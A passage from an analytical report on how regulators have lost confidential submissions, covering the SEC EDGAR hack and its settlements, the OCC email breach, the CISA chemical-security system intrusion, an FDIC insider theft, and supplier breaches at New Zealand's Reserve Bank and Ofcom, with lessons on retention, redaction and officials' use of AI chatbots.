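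The official explanation of why the 2016 discovery went no further is not public. The best available account is Bloomberg's, which says IT managers kept quiet because they had found no sign that anyone had taken secrets. The SEC's later promises fit this account. Markets Media's *SEC Strengthens Cybersecurity Profile* reports that staff would improve the procedures for escalating incidents, to give the whole agency better "visibility and understanding" of attacks, which suggests that the 2016 discovery had not been escalated well.

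I think the managers' rule was a bad one, even if they applied it honestly. Finding no evidence of theft means little unless we know how hard anyone looked, and in 2017 the same department needed four months and repeated prompting to find the traces. The managers may also not have known that companies were uploading real earnings in test filings. If they had, they would have seen that intruders in that part of the system were a market problem, and might have called the colleagues who were trying to explain suspicious trades. The SEC expected listed companies to disclose their own material cybersecurity incidents, which made its silence embarrassing whatever its legal duty was.

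Progress since then seems to have been slow, as outside evaluators still listed incident handling among the agency's problems years later. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *FY 2022 Independent Evaluation SEC Implementation FISMA 2014* lists difficulty building formal lessons learned into incident procedures. The office's *FY 2024 Independent Evaluation SEC Implementation of the FISMA of 2014* (2024) lists the handling of certain incidents as an area to improve. Both evaluations cover the whole agency, so they don't show that EDGAR itself had the same weakness.

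### Settlements and default judgments

The civil case produced modest settlements and two very large penalties that the SEC may never collect.

| Defendant | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| David Kwon | April 2020 | $165,474 in profits and $16,254 in interest, with any penalty left for later |
| Igor Sabodakha | April 2020 | $148,804 in profits, $20,945 in interest and a $148,804 penalty |
| Sungjin Cho | November 2020 | $175,000 penalty |
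| Ivan Olefir and his firm Capyield | November 2020 | $250,000 joint penalty |
| Oleksandr Ieremenko | July 2021 | $12,405,045 penalty by default |
| Andrey Sarafanov | July 2021 | $3,283,305 penalty by default |

The April figures come from the SEC's *Foreign National and American Trader Settle Fraud Charges in Edgar Hacking Case* (2020), the November figures from its *Three Traders Settle Fraud Charges in Edgar Hacking Case* (2020), and the default judgments from a later SEC release. The settlements total about $925,000. According to Law360's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Ieremenko et al*, Cho and Olefir had allegedly made nearly $2 million and agreed to pay $425,000. They also accepted limits on their trading in US securities.

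Sarafanov's penalty is exactly three times his alleged profit of $1,094,435. Ieremenko's is three times the $4.1 million that the whole scheme allegedly made. A default judgment means the defendant never answered the complaint, so no one contested the evidence in court. The settlements didn't test the evidence either. Kwon, for example, settled "without admitting or denying the allegations", according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey's *Judgment as to Defendant David Kwon* (2020).

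The evidence against the traders is disputed. The SEC called it "overwhelming". The SEC's evidence included the timing of the trades, which the traders repeatedly made between the theft of a file and the release of the results, with a success rate far higher than good guessing would produce. It also included a 2016 email in which Cho mentioned a 45% cut for a "coding team", which might mean the hackers. But Bloomberg reports that prosecutors, who have to meet a higher standard of proof, found nothing concrete tying the men to the crime beyond the trading records. Cho told the agents who searched his home that he had never traded on hacked information. He and his associates had also traded through American accounts in their own names or that of Cho's mother, which would be an odd choice for people hiding a conspiracy.

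I think the timing is good evidence that inside information was somehow reaching these accounts, but weaker evidence that each trader knew its source. The criminal indictment names only Ieremenko and Radchenko. Both were fugitives when prosecutors announced it, according to MarketBeat's *2 charged with hacking SEC computers in trading scheme* (2019), and the law presumes them innocent. In 2025 Bloomberg wrote that the most culpable people were still at large.

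### What the SEC changed

The SEC responded by creating a senior post for cybersecurity policy and hiring the security company FireEye to investigate the hack, according to Nextgov. The Hedge Fund Journal's *SEC Chairman Comments on Cyber Intrusion Review* reports that Clayton, in an October 2017 statement, divided the work into five streams and warned that it could take a long time.

The SEC also changed when it collects some data. Under a new reporting form, investment funds were due to send the agency non-public data every month. In early 2019 the SEC decided that they could record the data monthly but submit it at the end of the quarter. The agency would get the same information, but most of it would be older and less useful to a thief by the time it arrived. Delay does little harm when a regulator wants the data for long-term supervision, but it doesn't work for test filings, which have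 to arrive just before the real ones. For those, the regulator could insist on dummy figures or delete each file as soon as the check is finished. Deleting files overnight would not have stopped the thieves of 19 May, who needed only six minutes.

The SEC had planned to replace EDGAR since at least 2008. It paid two contractors $10.6 million for a design from 2014 onwards, Bloomberg reports, but after the breach it shelved the project and decided to strengthen the old system instead. Rick Heroux, the official in charge of the redesign, resigned in October 2018 and called EDGAR "old and brittle" in his letter. He had an interest in defending his project, but he also conceded that the SEC can't switch EDGAR off for a rebuild without disrupting the markets.

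In 2025 the SEC moved filers to EDGAR Next, which requires each person who files for a company to sign in with an individual account and a second proof of identity. This makes it harder to impersonate a filer with a stolen password and easier to see who submitted what. It is doubtful how much this would have helped in 2016, because Ieremenko allegedly bypassed the login controls.

The new logins relate more directly to the integrity of filings, since fraudsters have used EDGAR to post fake takeover announcements. XBRL US (2026) reports that the Inspector General has begun to evaluate how the SEC reviews requests to file on EDGAR and how it promotes the reliability of what filers submit.

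## What happened when a bank supervisor and a chemical security agency were breached?

Two other American agencies that were breached held some information about where firms are weak, which stays useful to an attacker for a long time, unlike the earnings reports stolen from the SEC. In February 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, learned that someone had been reading its staff's email. A year earlier, an intruder had got into the Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT), the system through which chemical plants sent their security plans to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

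### One account, many mailboxes

The OCC oversees more than 1,000 banks with over $16 trillion in assets, according to Sagalow (2025). Supervisory information is the non-public material that a regulator gathers or writes while examining a bank. Much of it is financial. According to unnamed sources cited in *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025), banks also regularly send the OCC reports on their cyber defences and assessments of their vulnerabilities.

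In a letter to bank chief executives, the OCC (2025) wrote that a Microsoft security team had warned it on 11 February about unusual activity between a service account and staff mailboxes. Someone was logging in to the account through a commercial VPN, which hides where a connection comes from. The next day the OCC confirmed that the activity was unauthorised and disabled the account.

A service account belongs to a piece of software instead of a person. An organisation may give one permission to open every mailbox so that the software can back them up or search them for records. Anyone who gets hold of that account can open the mailboxes too, without any official's password or second proof of identity. The officials notice nothing because their own logins work as usual.

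The OCC has not said what the compromised account was for or how the intruder took it over. A contractor managed the email system, and the agency says it has since tightened its oversight of that work. Two security firms, Mandiant and CrowdStrike, found no sign that the intruder had moved into other OCC systems, though the intruder may have had little reason to, being already able to read the executives' email.

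### What the OCC confirmed

Most of the reported figures come from a draft letter to Congress and unnamed people. Bloomberg's first detailed report, *Hackers spied on 100 U.S. bank regulators' emails for over a year* (Murphy and Bleiberg, 2025), used both. The OCC's own statements are vaguer about the scale.

| | OCC's public statements | Press reports |
|---|---|---|
| Mailboxes | "A number of" accounts, including executives' | About 103, including those of senior deputy comptrollers |
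| Emails | No total | Roughly 150,000 |
| Start of access | No date | May 2023 |
| End of access | 12 February 2025 | Early 2025 |
| Contents | Highly sensitive information on banks' financial condition, and non-public OCC information | Possibly also banks' cyber weaknesses |
| Culprit | Not named | Not known |

Finextra's *Major US banks dial down information sharing with OCC after email hack* gives June 2023 as the start of the breach. Either month would mean the intruder had access for about 20 months.

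The press figures, if they are right, work out to about 1,450 emails per mailbox, or about three per working day, which is far fewer than a senior official normally gets. The total may therefore count only the messages the intruder opened, although the press reports describe it as the number the intruder could reach.

The claim that the breach exposed banks' cyber weaknesses grew stronger as others repeated it. Robertson and colleagues wrote that banks feared the breach had exposed their vulnerability assessments and the contents of National Security Letters, which federal agencies send to banks during secret investigations. The OCC had not told the banks whether the emails contained any cybersecurity material. The Paypers, citing Bloomberg, then listed both kinds of document as exposed. Some of the emails quite likely discussed banks' weaknesses, given what examiners work on, but the OCC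 has not confirmed this.

The agency describes the breach as unauthorised access, while CyberScoop's *Treasury bureau notifies Congress that email hack was a major cybersecurity incident* describes it as a theft. The difference is small for email, because reading a message remotely sends its text to the reader's computer, where they can easily save it.

Nobody has publicly established who breached the OCC. Chinese state-sponsored hackers had broken into the Treasury, the OCC's parent department, through a supplier in 2024, but Murphy and Bleiberg's sources could not say whether the two intrusions were related. In a letter to the Treasury secretary, SIFMA's *Joint Trades Regulator Data Security Letter* (2025), four financial trade associations treated the OCC breach as an example of a nation-state attack but offered no evidence that a state was behind it.

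### How email becomes an archive

The intruder found supervisory information in the OCC's email. The OCC also has two systems built for exchanging files with banks, BankNet and a large file transfer service. It asked Mandiant to check both as a precaution, and its letter reports no intrusion into either.

Confidential submissions can end up in email through routine work. For example, a bank uploads the results of a penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break into its network. An examiner downloads the report and emails it to two colleagues, one of whom forwards it to a manager. Four people's mailboxes now contain a list of ways into the bank's network, though nobody decided to store it on the mail server. Deleting the report from the filing system would not remove those copies.

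Examinations generate a lot of such email. According to SIFMA, staff at its members and those of the other associations reported about 100 requests for information before an examination and another 75 to 100 during it. The associations were lobbying for fewer requests, so they had reason to choose high figures. Even so, a supervisor of 1,000 banks will accumulate many attachments. Lisa Sotto, a cybersecurity lawyer, told Sagalow she would have liked the OCC to move sensitive material to a more secure archive, but thought it "extremely difficult" to catch everything when people rely so heavily on email.

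The compromised emails had become an unplanned archive with no catalogue. By mid-April the OCC knew which messages the intruder had accessed, but its data scientists and outside specialists, after two months of reading, were still working out what the messages contained. The agency promised to give banks the email domains that appeared in them, so that each bank could look up what it had sent. A filing system that recorded who submitted each document would have provided much of this information directly.

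The OCC's slow review of the emails also explains some of its early reassurance. Its first public notice, published on 26 February and reproduced in Mondo Visione's *US Office Of The Comptroller Of The Currency Reports Security Incident* (2025), described a "limited number" of affected accounts and reported no indication of any impact on the financial sector. On 7 April, 54 days after confirming the intrusion, the agency concluded that it was a major incident, and the next day the OCC (2025) announced that the emails included highly sensitive information about banks. The agency had not read enough of the emails by February to know much about the breach, so the first notice may have been an honest account of what it knew.

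### The banks' withdrawal

JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon (BNY) stopped sharing information with the OCC electronically, according to unnamed sources who spoke to Robertson and colleagues. Banking Dive, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that Bank of America also paused sharing, while The Paypers reported that it rerouted information through channels it considered safer. Both reports could be true if the bank closed one channel and used another.

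Citigroup reportedly kept sharing information as before. A source told Banking Dive that the bank had not usually emailed classified information, so it had less to stop. Citigroup was also under an OCC consent order, so it was supervised more tightly than its peers. The Paypers says this is why it kept sharing, but Robertson and colleagues, whose report The Paypers draws on, mention the order without giving it as the reason.

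According to the OCC, examiners working on the banks' premises could still see what they needed, so the banks had restricted how they shared information but had not refused supervision. David Weber, a former OCC enforcement lawyer, told Bloomberg that the move signalled "a fundamental breakdown of the examination authority of the OCC", which seems too strong. Still, the episode shows that firms with a legal duty to submit information have some leverage. Although a national bank can't quickly switch supervisors, it can make its supervisor inspect the files in person.

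Carleton Goss, another former OCC lawyer, thought the banks' position was reasonable because they owe confidentiality to other parties too. Sagalow's interviewees discussed alternatives including paper, flash drives and encrypted file-sharing platforms. Paper and flash drives are slow, and a courier can lose them.

According to SIFMA's 2025 letter, banks treated their regulator much as they would a hacked supplier, activating their third-party risk procedures and disconnecting. But some local examiners still expected them to send sensitive data through the existing channels while headquarters investigated the breach. On 9 June 2025, four months after Microsoft's warning, firms were still reconnecting. The OCC had by then supplied independent attestations for certain systems, but the associations did not want it to force banks to reconnect before they had completed their own checks.

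It is not clear when electronic sharing fully resumed, or whether it ever returned to what it had been. In July 2026 the industry group SIFMA published guidance for its members, *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators*, which reports that some institutions let regulators see certain material only on site and sometimes decline to provide files at all.

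Regulators had partly accepted the change by then. The three main federal bank supervisors (the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC) said in their *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026) that they would consider reviewing highly sensitive documents, such as network diagrams, detailed penetration test results and succession plans, on site or on the bank's own systems. Banks have to identify these documents themselves, and examiners may still take a copy if they decide the supervisory record needs one.

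The agencies don't mention the OCC breach in their statement. Mondaq's *Banking Agencies Coordinate Handling Of Highly Sensitive Examination Information*, a legal commentary, suggests that the statement may be a response to it. SIFMA says that regulators worked with the industry on new practices after the OCC and Treasury incidents. It also wants more than the agencies have granted, arguing that banks should not share penetration test results or detailed network diagrams externally at all. A supervisor that accepted this would have to rely on a bank's own account of how well its defences had held up.

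### Reviews and reforms at the OCC

Rodney Hood, the acting head of the OCC, blamed the breach partly on "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies". He also promised accountability for "any missed internal findings", which suggests that someone inside the agency may have reported a relevant weakness earlier, but he did not say what it was. In July 2024, the OCC had publicly described its security programme as "comprehensive", according to The Stack's *Department of Treasury declares major incident over OCC breach*. By the dates reported in the press, the intruder had then been in the mailboxes for more than a year.

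The Treasury Office of Inspector General had criticised the agency's security long before the breach, in an audit titled *OCC's Network and Systems Security Controls Were Deficient*, though this doesn't show that the same faults survived until 2023. After the breach, the OCC commissioned several outside reviews and promised to act on their recommendations. The reviews' full findings do not appear to be public, so it is still unclear why the agency's own monitoring missed the account for so long.

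The OCC raised the standing of its IT and security function in a June 2025 restructuring, according to Brandt's *Banks Pull Back After OCC Hack, Now the Regulator Is Rethinking Security*. Jonathan Gould, who now heads the OCC, later told a House committee that it had hired a new chief information security officer and a technology chief from the banking sector. FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* reports that he also stressed the scrutiny of "public-facing portals". The intruder used an administrative account in the email system, so better portals would not have stopped the breach.

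### What the chemical security system held

The CISA (2024) letter to the companies names five kinds of record in CSAT that the intruder might have reached:

- Top-Screen surveys, in which a plant reported which chemicals of interest it had, how much and how it stored them.
- Security vulnerability assessments, which could record weaknesses as mundane as poor training or a lack of resources.
- Site security plans.
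- Personal details of employees and visitors whom the government checked for terrorist ties.
- User accounts, with names, job titles and business contact details.

The surveys make the security plans more dangerous, because an attacker could use the surveys to choose a plant. In an April 2024 notice to Congress, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, played this down somewhat, writing that much of the information apart from the personal data might be available from public sources. That is plausible for a plant's address or main products, but less plausible for its alarms and untrained guards. The anti-terrorism programme behind CSAT had a special category of protected information for this sort of material.

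The notice became public with a letter from Senator Charles Grassley, who was pressing CISA for answers (Grassley, 2025). The notice is more candid than CISA's public statements on several points.

### How the intruder got in

Hackers were exploiting two flaws in Ivanti's remote-access products at the time, according to TechTarget's *CISA discloses breach of Chemical Security Assessment Tool*. One let an outsider bypass the login, and the other let them run commands on the device. An attacker using both could have installed the webshell that CISA found on its Ivanti appliance.

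On 19 January 2024, CISA ordered federal agencies to protect themselves against the flaws, and its director later told Grassley that CISA had "rapidly complied" on its own systems. CISA dates the start of the intrusion to 23 January, four days after the order, and has not publicly explained how the intruder succeeded. The protective steps may have come too late or failed. CISA also found in laboratory tests that Ivanti's tool for checking whether a device had been hacked was unreliable.

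A security researcher and one of CISA's vendors alerted the agency on 25 and 26 January, much as outsiders had alerted the OCC, and CISA took the system offline. According to CISA's reply to Grassley, intruders used Ivanti flaws to enter both this system and a second one, the CISA Gateway, so both breaches may belong to the same campaign.

DHS had not identified the intruder by April 2024. It noted that the tactics resembled those in CISA's warnings about state-sponsored hackers, and TechTarget reports that a Chinese state group was the first to exploit the flaws. But the flaws had been public for days by 23 January, so other groups could have used them too.

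### "No evidence of exfiltration"

CISA found no evidence of exfiltration, which is compatible with its warning of "potential unauthorized access". Investigators look for traces of copying, such as large transfers in network records, and a system that keeps poor records may not have any even if data was copied.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of intruders in this position copy data. If the system's records would contain evidence of nine thefts out of ten, finding none lowers the probability of a theft from 30% to about 4%. If they would contain evidence of only two out of ten, finding none lowers it only to about 26%.

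CSAT seems to have been closer to the second situation. The DHS notice calls the system "antiquated" and says that because of its limited visibility, CISA "cannot disprove access or exfiltration with a high degree of confidence". CISA's letter of 20 June omits this caveat and says the investigation had concluded without identifying any access beyond the Ivanti device. Two more months of forensic work may have made the agency more confident, but it could not have recreated records that the system never made. Operators deciding whether to move a plant's alarms would have wanted to know that those records were missing.

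### Encryption and the keys

CISA also reassured companies that it had encrypted everything in CSAT with AES-256, a standard method that nobody is known to be able to break by guessing the key. An intruder who copies encrypted files can't read them without the key, so the protection depends on where the key is stored.

According to the DHS notice, CISA found copies of the encryption keys inside the CSAT environment. CISA said the system's design would have hidden them from the intruder, and it found no evidence that anyone had used them. The June letter says only that the keys were "hidden from the type of access the threat actor had", and doesn't mention that copies were stored alongside the data.

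If the intruder never got beyond the Ivanti device, the files probably stayed unreadable, but the claim that the intruder went no further relies on the same limited records. Even when stored data is encrypted, the application has to decrypt a security plan whenever an authorised user opens it, so an intruder who can impersonate that user or take control of the application can read the plan without finding the key. CISA had further access controls between the applications, which would have made this harder.

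### The 506,191 people

The vetting records contained personal information on 506,191 people, according to the DHS notice. Every record had a full name and date of birth, nearly all had the person's gender, and fewer than half had their citizenship. Fewer than 1% of the records, covering at most about 5,000 people, contained additional details such as passport or trusted-traveller numbers. CISA included these in its list of possible contents, which made the breach sound worse than it probably was for most of the people affected.

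Grassley writes that the agencies deemed the threat "moderate" even though the intruder had access for two days. But the rating in the notice covers only the risk of harm to the individuals in the vetting records, not the risk to the plants or the people living near them. DHS made the assessment under privacy rules about personal data, so a stolen security plan could hardly affect the result.

CISA had no addresses for the people it had vetted because it had never had authority to collect them. This limited what an intruder could steal, but it also meant the agency could not write to them directly. It had to ask the plants to pass on the warning voluntarily, and it offered identity protection to people vetted since December 2015.

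### Data that outlived the programme

The programme that collected this information was no longer in force at the time of the intrusion. Its requirement for plants to submit assessments had expired six months earlier, in July 2023, TechTarget reports. CISA's letter covers submissions from June 2007 to July 2023, so the system still held up to 16 years of records. It could also still be reached through a remote-access device.

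CISA has not explained in its notices why it kept the records. It may have hoped that Congress would revive the programme, in which case deleting everything would have forced thousands of plants to file again. Federal rules on preserving records may also have prevented deletion. Neither reason required keeping the data on a connected system. CISA could have copied the records to offline storage and switched CSAT off, and the flaws in the Ivanti appliance would then not have put them at risk.

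During those six months, the regulator had little use for the files because it had no active programme, but a plan of a plant's fences and alarms was as useful to an attacker as before. Plans do go out of date, but old ones can still show where the tanks are because plants rarely move them. A fixed retention limit would have forced somebody to decide in July 2023 whether the files still needed to be there.

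The OCC had a similar problem, though no law had expired, because attachments from finished examinations stay in mailboxes until someone deletes them. In 2025, the trade associations asked regulators to purge highly sensitive information they already held, which would leave less for a future intruder to find.

### The longer breach left better records

The OCC's intruder had access for about 20 months, if the press dates are right, and CISA's for no more than four days. Even so, the OCC knows more than CISA in one respect about what it lost. Its email ran on Microsoft's cloud, which kept logs, and by April 2025 the agency could list the compromised mailboxes, the dates, and the individual messages and attachments that the intruder had accessed, although it still had to find out what they contained.

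CISA, by contrast, knew exactly what CSAT contained, because plants had filled in standard forms, but it could not reliably tell from the old system whether anyone had opened them. Its storage was better designed in other ways, with records encrypted and separated by application, whereas the OCC's service account gave access to multiple officials' mailboxes.

Banks can learn from the OCC's list whether they need to quickly fix the weaknesses found in their penetration tests. But every chemical plant in CSAT got the same warning, and none could tell whether anyone had read its plan. CISA advised the plants to maintain their security measures and change any reused passwords. In March 2025, more than a year after the intrusion, Grassley was still asking for the results of the forensic analysis.

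## How do insiders, suppliers and publishing mistakes expose submissions?

Unlike the intruders at the OCC and CISA, employees already have a login. A regulator's file-sharing supplier may hold the documents on a system outside the regulator's main network. Officials can also release documents by accident.

### A departing employee at the FDIC

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures bank deposits in the United States and handles bank failures. The largest financial companies must send it a resolution plan, or "living will", describing how they could go through bankruptcy without destabilising the financial system. A plan can list a company's critical suppliers, its data centre locations, and what the company would or would not do to support clients in a crisis. It also covers potential weaknesses, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Senior Employee at FDIC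 Convicted of Embezzling Confidential Documents*.

Allison Aytes was a senior employee in the FDIC office that handled these plans. In August 2015 she used her work computer to apply for jobs at companies that had filed them. On 27 August, a day after someone contacted her about a possible job at one bank, she printed material from that bank's plan. She resigned on 16 September, and on her last day she copied parts of several plans onto USB drives.

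On 29 September, FDIC staff noticed the copying through a data loss prevention tool, which monitors sensitive files leaving the network. *The FDIC's Controls for Mitigating the Risk of an Unauthorized Release* (2016), an audit by the FDIC's Office of Inspector General that describes the same case without naming Aytes, found that she had taken the summary and the main strategy from three plans. When law enforcement officers recovered the USB device, they also found a printed summary of a fourth plan, which apparently nobody had noticed was missing. After resigning, she had interviewed at two of the four companies whose plans she took.

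A jury convicted Aytes in December 2018 of stealing government property. The Trade Secrets Act would have been a poor fit because it punishes disclosure, and the U.S. Department of Justice does not mention her showing the plans to anyone.

The FDIC had tried to prevent this kind of theft. In 2013 it began blocking staff with access to the plans from copying files to removable media, and its records show that it added Aytes to the blocked group that November. Its technicians later found that the security software on her computer had a flaw that could let a user bypass the block. The agency had no procedure for checking that the block worked, and the office's permanent security manager had left in April 2014. In July 2014 the FDIC Office of Inspector General audited the protection of the plans and made seven recommendations. The FDIC acted on all seven, but Aytes was still able to copy the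 files 14 months after the audit.

She also had access to far more than she needed. Staff in her position could view, download and print every company's plans unless they had declared a conflict of interest. Some kept copies outside the official document system, so people who lost access to that system might still have access to the plans.

During 2015 her managers sent her a formal letter, put her on a performance improvement plan and suspended her for five days. A few months before she left, she had emailed sensitive information, unencrypted, to two personal accounts and refused to accept that this was against the rules. Despite these warning signs, she kept full access until her last day. Officials told the auditors that restricting it could have led to a legal claim that the FDIC was treating her unfairly.

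That was a reasonable worry, and a rule that applies to everyone would partly address it. For example, the FDIC could stop anyone who has resigned from downloading or printing plans without a manager's approval. That rule would not have covered what Aytes printed in August, before she resigned. Cutting off access for everyone in a dispute with management would catch more people like her, but it would also punish staff who complain for good reasons, and regulators sometimes need those complaints to discover their own security failures.

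The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *The FDIC's Response, Reporting, and Interactions with Congress Concerning Information Security Incidents* counts Aytes's case among eight in late 2015 and early 2016 in which departing employees improperly took sensitive information. The other seven involved personal data such as Social Security numbers. In March 2016 the FDIC banned copying to removable media without a director's approval. By late June, 1,089 of its 16,922 network accounts, about 6%, still had permission to copy to such media.

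### Unencrypted laptops at the SEC

An employee can expose a submission without intending to steal it. The SEC used to run a small computer security lab whose staff inspected the networks of stock exchanges and of clearing agencies, which settle trades. In January 2011, the agency's Inspector General began investigating the lab after an anonymous complaint. *Investigation Into Misuse of Resources and Violations of Information Technology Security Policies* (SEC Office of Inspector General, 2012) found that staff had taken unencrypted laptops on inspections, even though SEC policy required every laptop to be encrypted.

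A login password does not protect the data on an unencrypted laptop, because a thief can remove the disk and read it on another machine. One inspector admitted leaving his laptop in hotel rooms and at the exchanges when he went out for meals, and using it on hotel wireless networks. Staff also downloaded free software onto the laptops through the lab's unfiltered internet connection, which could have infected laptops they later took into an exchange.

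When investigators asked for proof that its laptops were protected, the lab supplied details of nine of the 28. Five of the nine had no encryption and four had no antivirus software. A screenshot of another laptop showed encryption switched on, but its user admitted that he had turned it on only for the screenshot. It had been off when he took the laptop on inspections. A regulator checking its own security should therefore test the machines themselves.

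The lab staff knew they should protect their laptops. The SEC spent an average of about $20,000 a year training each of them. But the lab bought its own laptops, so the SEC's IT department never set them up with the usual protections, and staff could switch off any protection they had installed themselves. Several managers could not get into the lab with their own badges. Having the IT department configure the laptops would probably have helped more than additional training.

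Nobody reported a laptop lost or stolen, so this case is an exposure, not a confirmed breach. The SEC Office of Inspector General warned that someone could still have compromised any of the unprotected machines, and the SEC hired an outside firm to examine some of them. The published report is heavily redacted, so the laptops' contents are only partly public. One inspector testified that he had downloaded data from exchanges onto his laptop. eWeek, citing Reuters, reported that the division tracked exchanges' information infrastructure and disaster plans, and that members of the group had attended Black Hat, a conference for hackers and security professionals.

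Exchanges took part in these inspections voluntarily at the time, so an exchange that distrusted the inspectors' laptops could have refused to let the inspectors in, but the SEC was drafting a rule to make the programme's standards mandatory. The lab's lapses later led the SEC Office of Inspector General to audit how the whole agency protected its laptops, after the office's earlier work had found weaknesses in the inventory and in encryption.

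### Accellion and the Reserve Bank of New Zealand

Regulators often exchange files with companies through a commercial file-transfer product. The company uploads a document to a web page and an official downloads it. This is usually safer than email, though the server has to accept outside connections.

The Reserve Bank of New Zealand, which supervises the country's banks, used Accellion FTA. A criminal group began exploiting an unknown flaw in it on 16 December 2020, according to a forensic report quoted in KPMG's *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Incident Assessment* (2021). Accellion discovered the flaw and released a fix that month, but its email tool failed to send customers the notices. The Reserve Bank heard about the fix on 6 January 2021 and installed it the next day, after the intruders had already got in.

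Accellion's failure to send the emails was outside the Reserve Bank's control, but some other failures were not. The product had sent automatic alerts about possible malicious activity in December, and support staff did not act on them. KPMG also found that officials had gradually started using the transfer tool to store documents and work on them together, contrary to the Reserve Bank's 2014 guidelines. Following the guidelines would have "significantly reduced the volume of information at risk".

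Suppose companies upload 20 files every working day. If officials delete each file after a day, an intruder finds about 20. If nobody deletes anything for five years, the intruder finds about 25,000. Prompt deletion limits what one break-in can yield, even if the regulator doesn't know about the flaw, but it would not stop thieves as fast as those in the EDGAR breach.

The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Our response to the data breach* explains that the stolen "files" were individual submissions by organisations. For security reasons, the bank does not reveal how many there were, what they contained or who sent them. It paid no ransom and put the final cost of its response at about NZ$3.5 million, including NZ$1.8 million for outside specialists. Its own staff spent 17,500 hours on the response, roughly a year's work for ten people. The cost figure excludes later security improvements and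 what the theft cost the organisations. In May 2021 the Reserve Bank of New Zealand (2021) repeated its apology to everyone affected.

### MOVEit and Ofcom

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, had a similar breach in 2023. Clop, a Russian-speaking criminal gang, exploited a flaw in the file-transfer product MOVEit, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom data stolen in MOVEit cyber attack*. The flaw allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands where a website expects ordinary input, such as a name, and the software runs them.

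Ofcom (2023) confirmed on 12 June that the attackers had downloaded a limited amount of information about companies it regulates, some of it confidential, and personal data on 412 of its employees. Ofcom stopped using MOVEit and alerted the companies. It did not say in its statement how it discovered the theft or what kind of company information the attackers took.

Ofcom also stressed that the attack had not compromised any of its own systems. That helps to show how far the intruders got, but it matters little to a company whose confidential information they downloaded. Even a regulator that protects its own network well can lose a submission that it has put somewhere else.

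### One flaw, many regulators

Customers of a file-transfer product generally run the same code, so attackers who breach one can breach the others with little extra effort. They can often identify the product from its login page and list targets before the supplier knows anything is wrong. The MOVEit attack potentially affected hundreds of organisations, according to The Record's *Confidential data downloaded from UK regulator Ofcom in cyberattack*.

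A gang might never spend months looking for a flaw in one communications regulator's systems, but it has good reason to do so if the same flaw gives it access to hundreds of organisations. The Reserve Bank's governor said the Accellion attack was not aimed specifically at the bank, according to iTnews' *Accellion hack behind Reserve Bank of NZ data breach*. The attackers probably did not need to know what a regulator's files were worth before copying them.

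Shared products can also cause several regulators to lose data at once. If a company files the same document with three regulators that use the same transfer product, a single flaw can expose every copy, even if their systems are otherwise separate. The company may also use that product, which could expose its own copy.

Regulators are probably still better off buying a good transfer product and planning for its failure than building their own. The SEC ran EDGAR as its own system, and hackers got in anyway. A widely used product has more people looking for its flaws, and its supplier can fix a flaw for everyone, provided customers hear about it. To prepare for a failure, officials can delete files promptly and have somebody read the alerts. A company can encrypt a very sensitive document before uploading it and keep the key off the transfer server.

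### Early disclosure and failed redaction

The Reserve Bank of New Zealand had mishandled sensitive information before the Accellion breach. In late 2020 it hired the consultancy Deloitte to investigate two incidents. In one, staff had wrongly stored sensitive information in a draft internal report. In the other, the bank accidentally disclosed information to a small group of financial firms shortly before making it public. The bank does not describe the information or identify it as any company's submission. If the information disclosed early could move markets, those firms briefly had the same kind of advantage as the EDGAR traders.

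Redaction can fail even when officials know exactly which passages to hide. A PDF is largely a set of instructions for drawing a page. One instruction might put the words "price per kilo: $410" on the page, and a later one might draw a black rectangle over them. The reader sees only the rectangle, but the words are still in the file, so the reader can select the area and copy the price into another document. Black highlighting in a word processor can fail in the same way. A scanned page may have a similar problem, because scanning software often adds an invisible layer of text to make the document searchable.

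Proper redaction deletes the words before placing a rectangle over the space. A cautious official then checks the final file, since it may contain confidential text even if an earlier draft was clean. They can search it for the deleted words and paste its full text into a plain document to see whether any hidden text appears. They also need to look for comments, earlier versions and spreadsheets embedded behind charts.

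Even completely deleted information can be exposed if readers can work it out from what remains. Suppose a table shows that a company's three factories produce 100 tonnes a year in total, and the regulator deletes one factory's output but leaves the other two at 40 and 35. The missing figure must be 25. Software that checks for hidden text won't catch this, so somebody who understands the document has to read the redacted version as a competitor would.

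### Officials' use of outside AI tools

An official who uploads a 300-page submission to a public AI chatbot for a summary puts a copy on the provider's servers. Depending on the terms and settings, the provider may keep the conversation, let some staff review it, or use it to train later models. Anyone who takes over the official's chatbot account may also be able to open the conversation history.

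An official who uploads a submission to a chatbot leaks it as soon as the file reaches a provider that has no authority to hold it, even if nobody there reads it. A later model could repeat part of the text if the provider trains on it, but the stored copy is probably the bigger risk because it contains the whole submission and can be exposed whether or not a model memorises any of it. The official's questions may be sensitive too. For example, asking whether a vaccine's impurity level is a reason to reject it tells the provider what the regulator is worried about. If an AI company made the submission, the chatbot's provider may be one of its competitors.

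An approved tool can be much safer if the regulator's contract limits how long the provider keeps files, who can see them and whether it can train on them. The provider is still another supplier holding confidential submissions, with the same risk of a flaw that affects many customers. A ban on outside tools is hard to enforce on officials' own phones, so offering a good approved tool will probably prevent more leaks than a ban alone.

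| Route | What failed | How it was discovered | What would have stopped or limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider: FDIC, 2015 | The USB block, and limits on who could open which plans | Monitoring software, after the employee had resigned | Testing the block, and giving staff only the plans they needed |
| Careless handling: SEC, reported in 2012 | The lab set up its own laptops, some without encryption | Anonymous complaint | Encryption set up by the IT department that users could not turn off |
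| Supplier: Reserve Bank of New Zealand, 2020 | An unknown flaw in Accellion, missed alerts and stored files | Late notice from the supplier | Acting on the alerts and deleting files after transfer |
| Supplier: Ofcom, 2023 | A flaw in MOVEit | Not stated by Ofcom | Encrypting files before upload, with the key kept elsewhere |
| Early disclosure: Reserve Bank of New Zealand, by late 2020 | Information went to some firms before publication | Not stated by the bank | Possibly a second person's approval before release |
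| Failed redaction, in general | The text stayed in the file or could be worked out | Often by a reader, after publication | Deleting the text and testing the final file |
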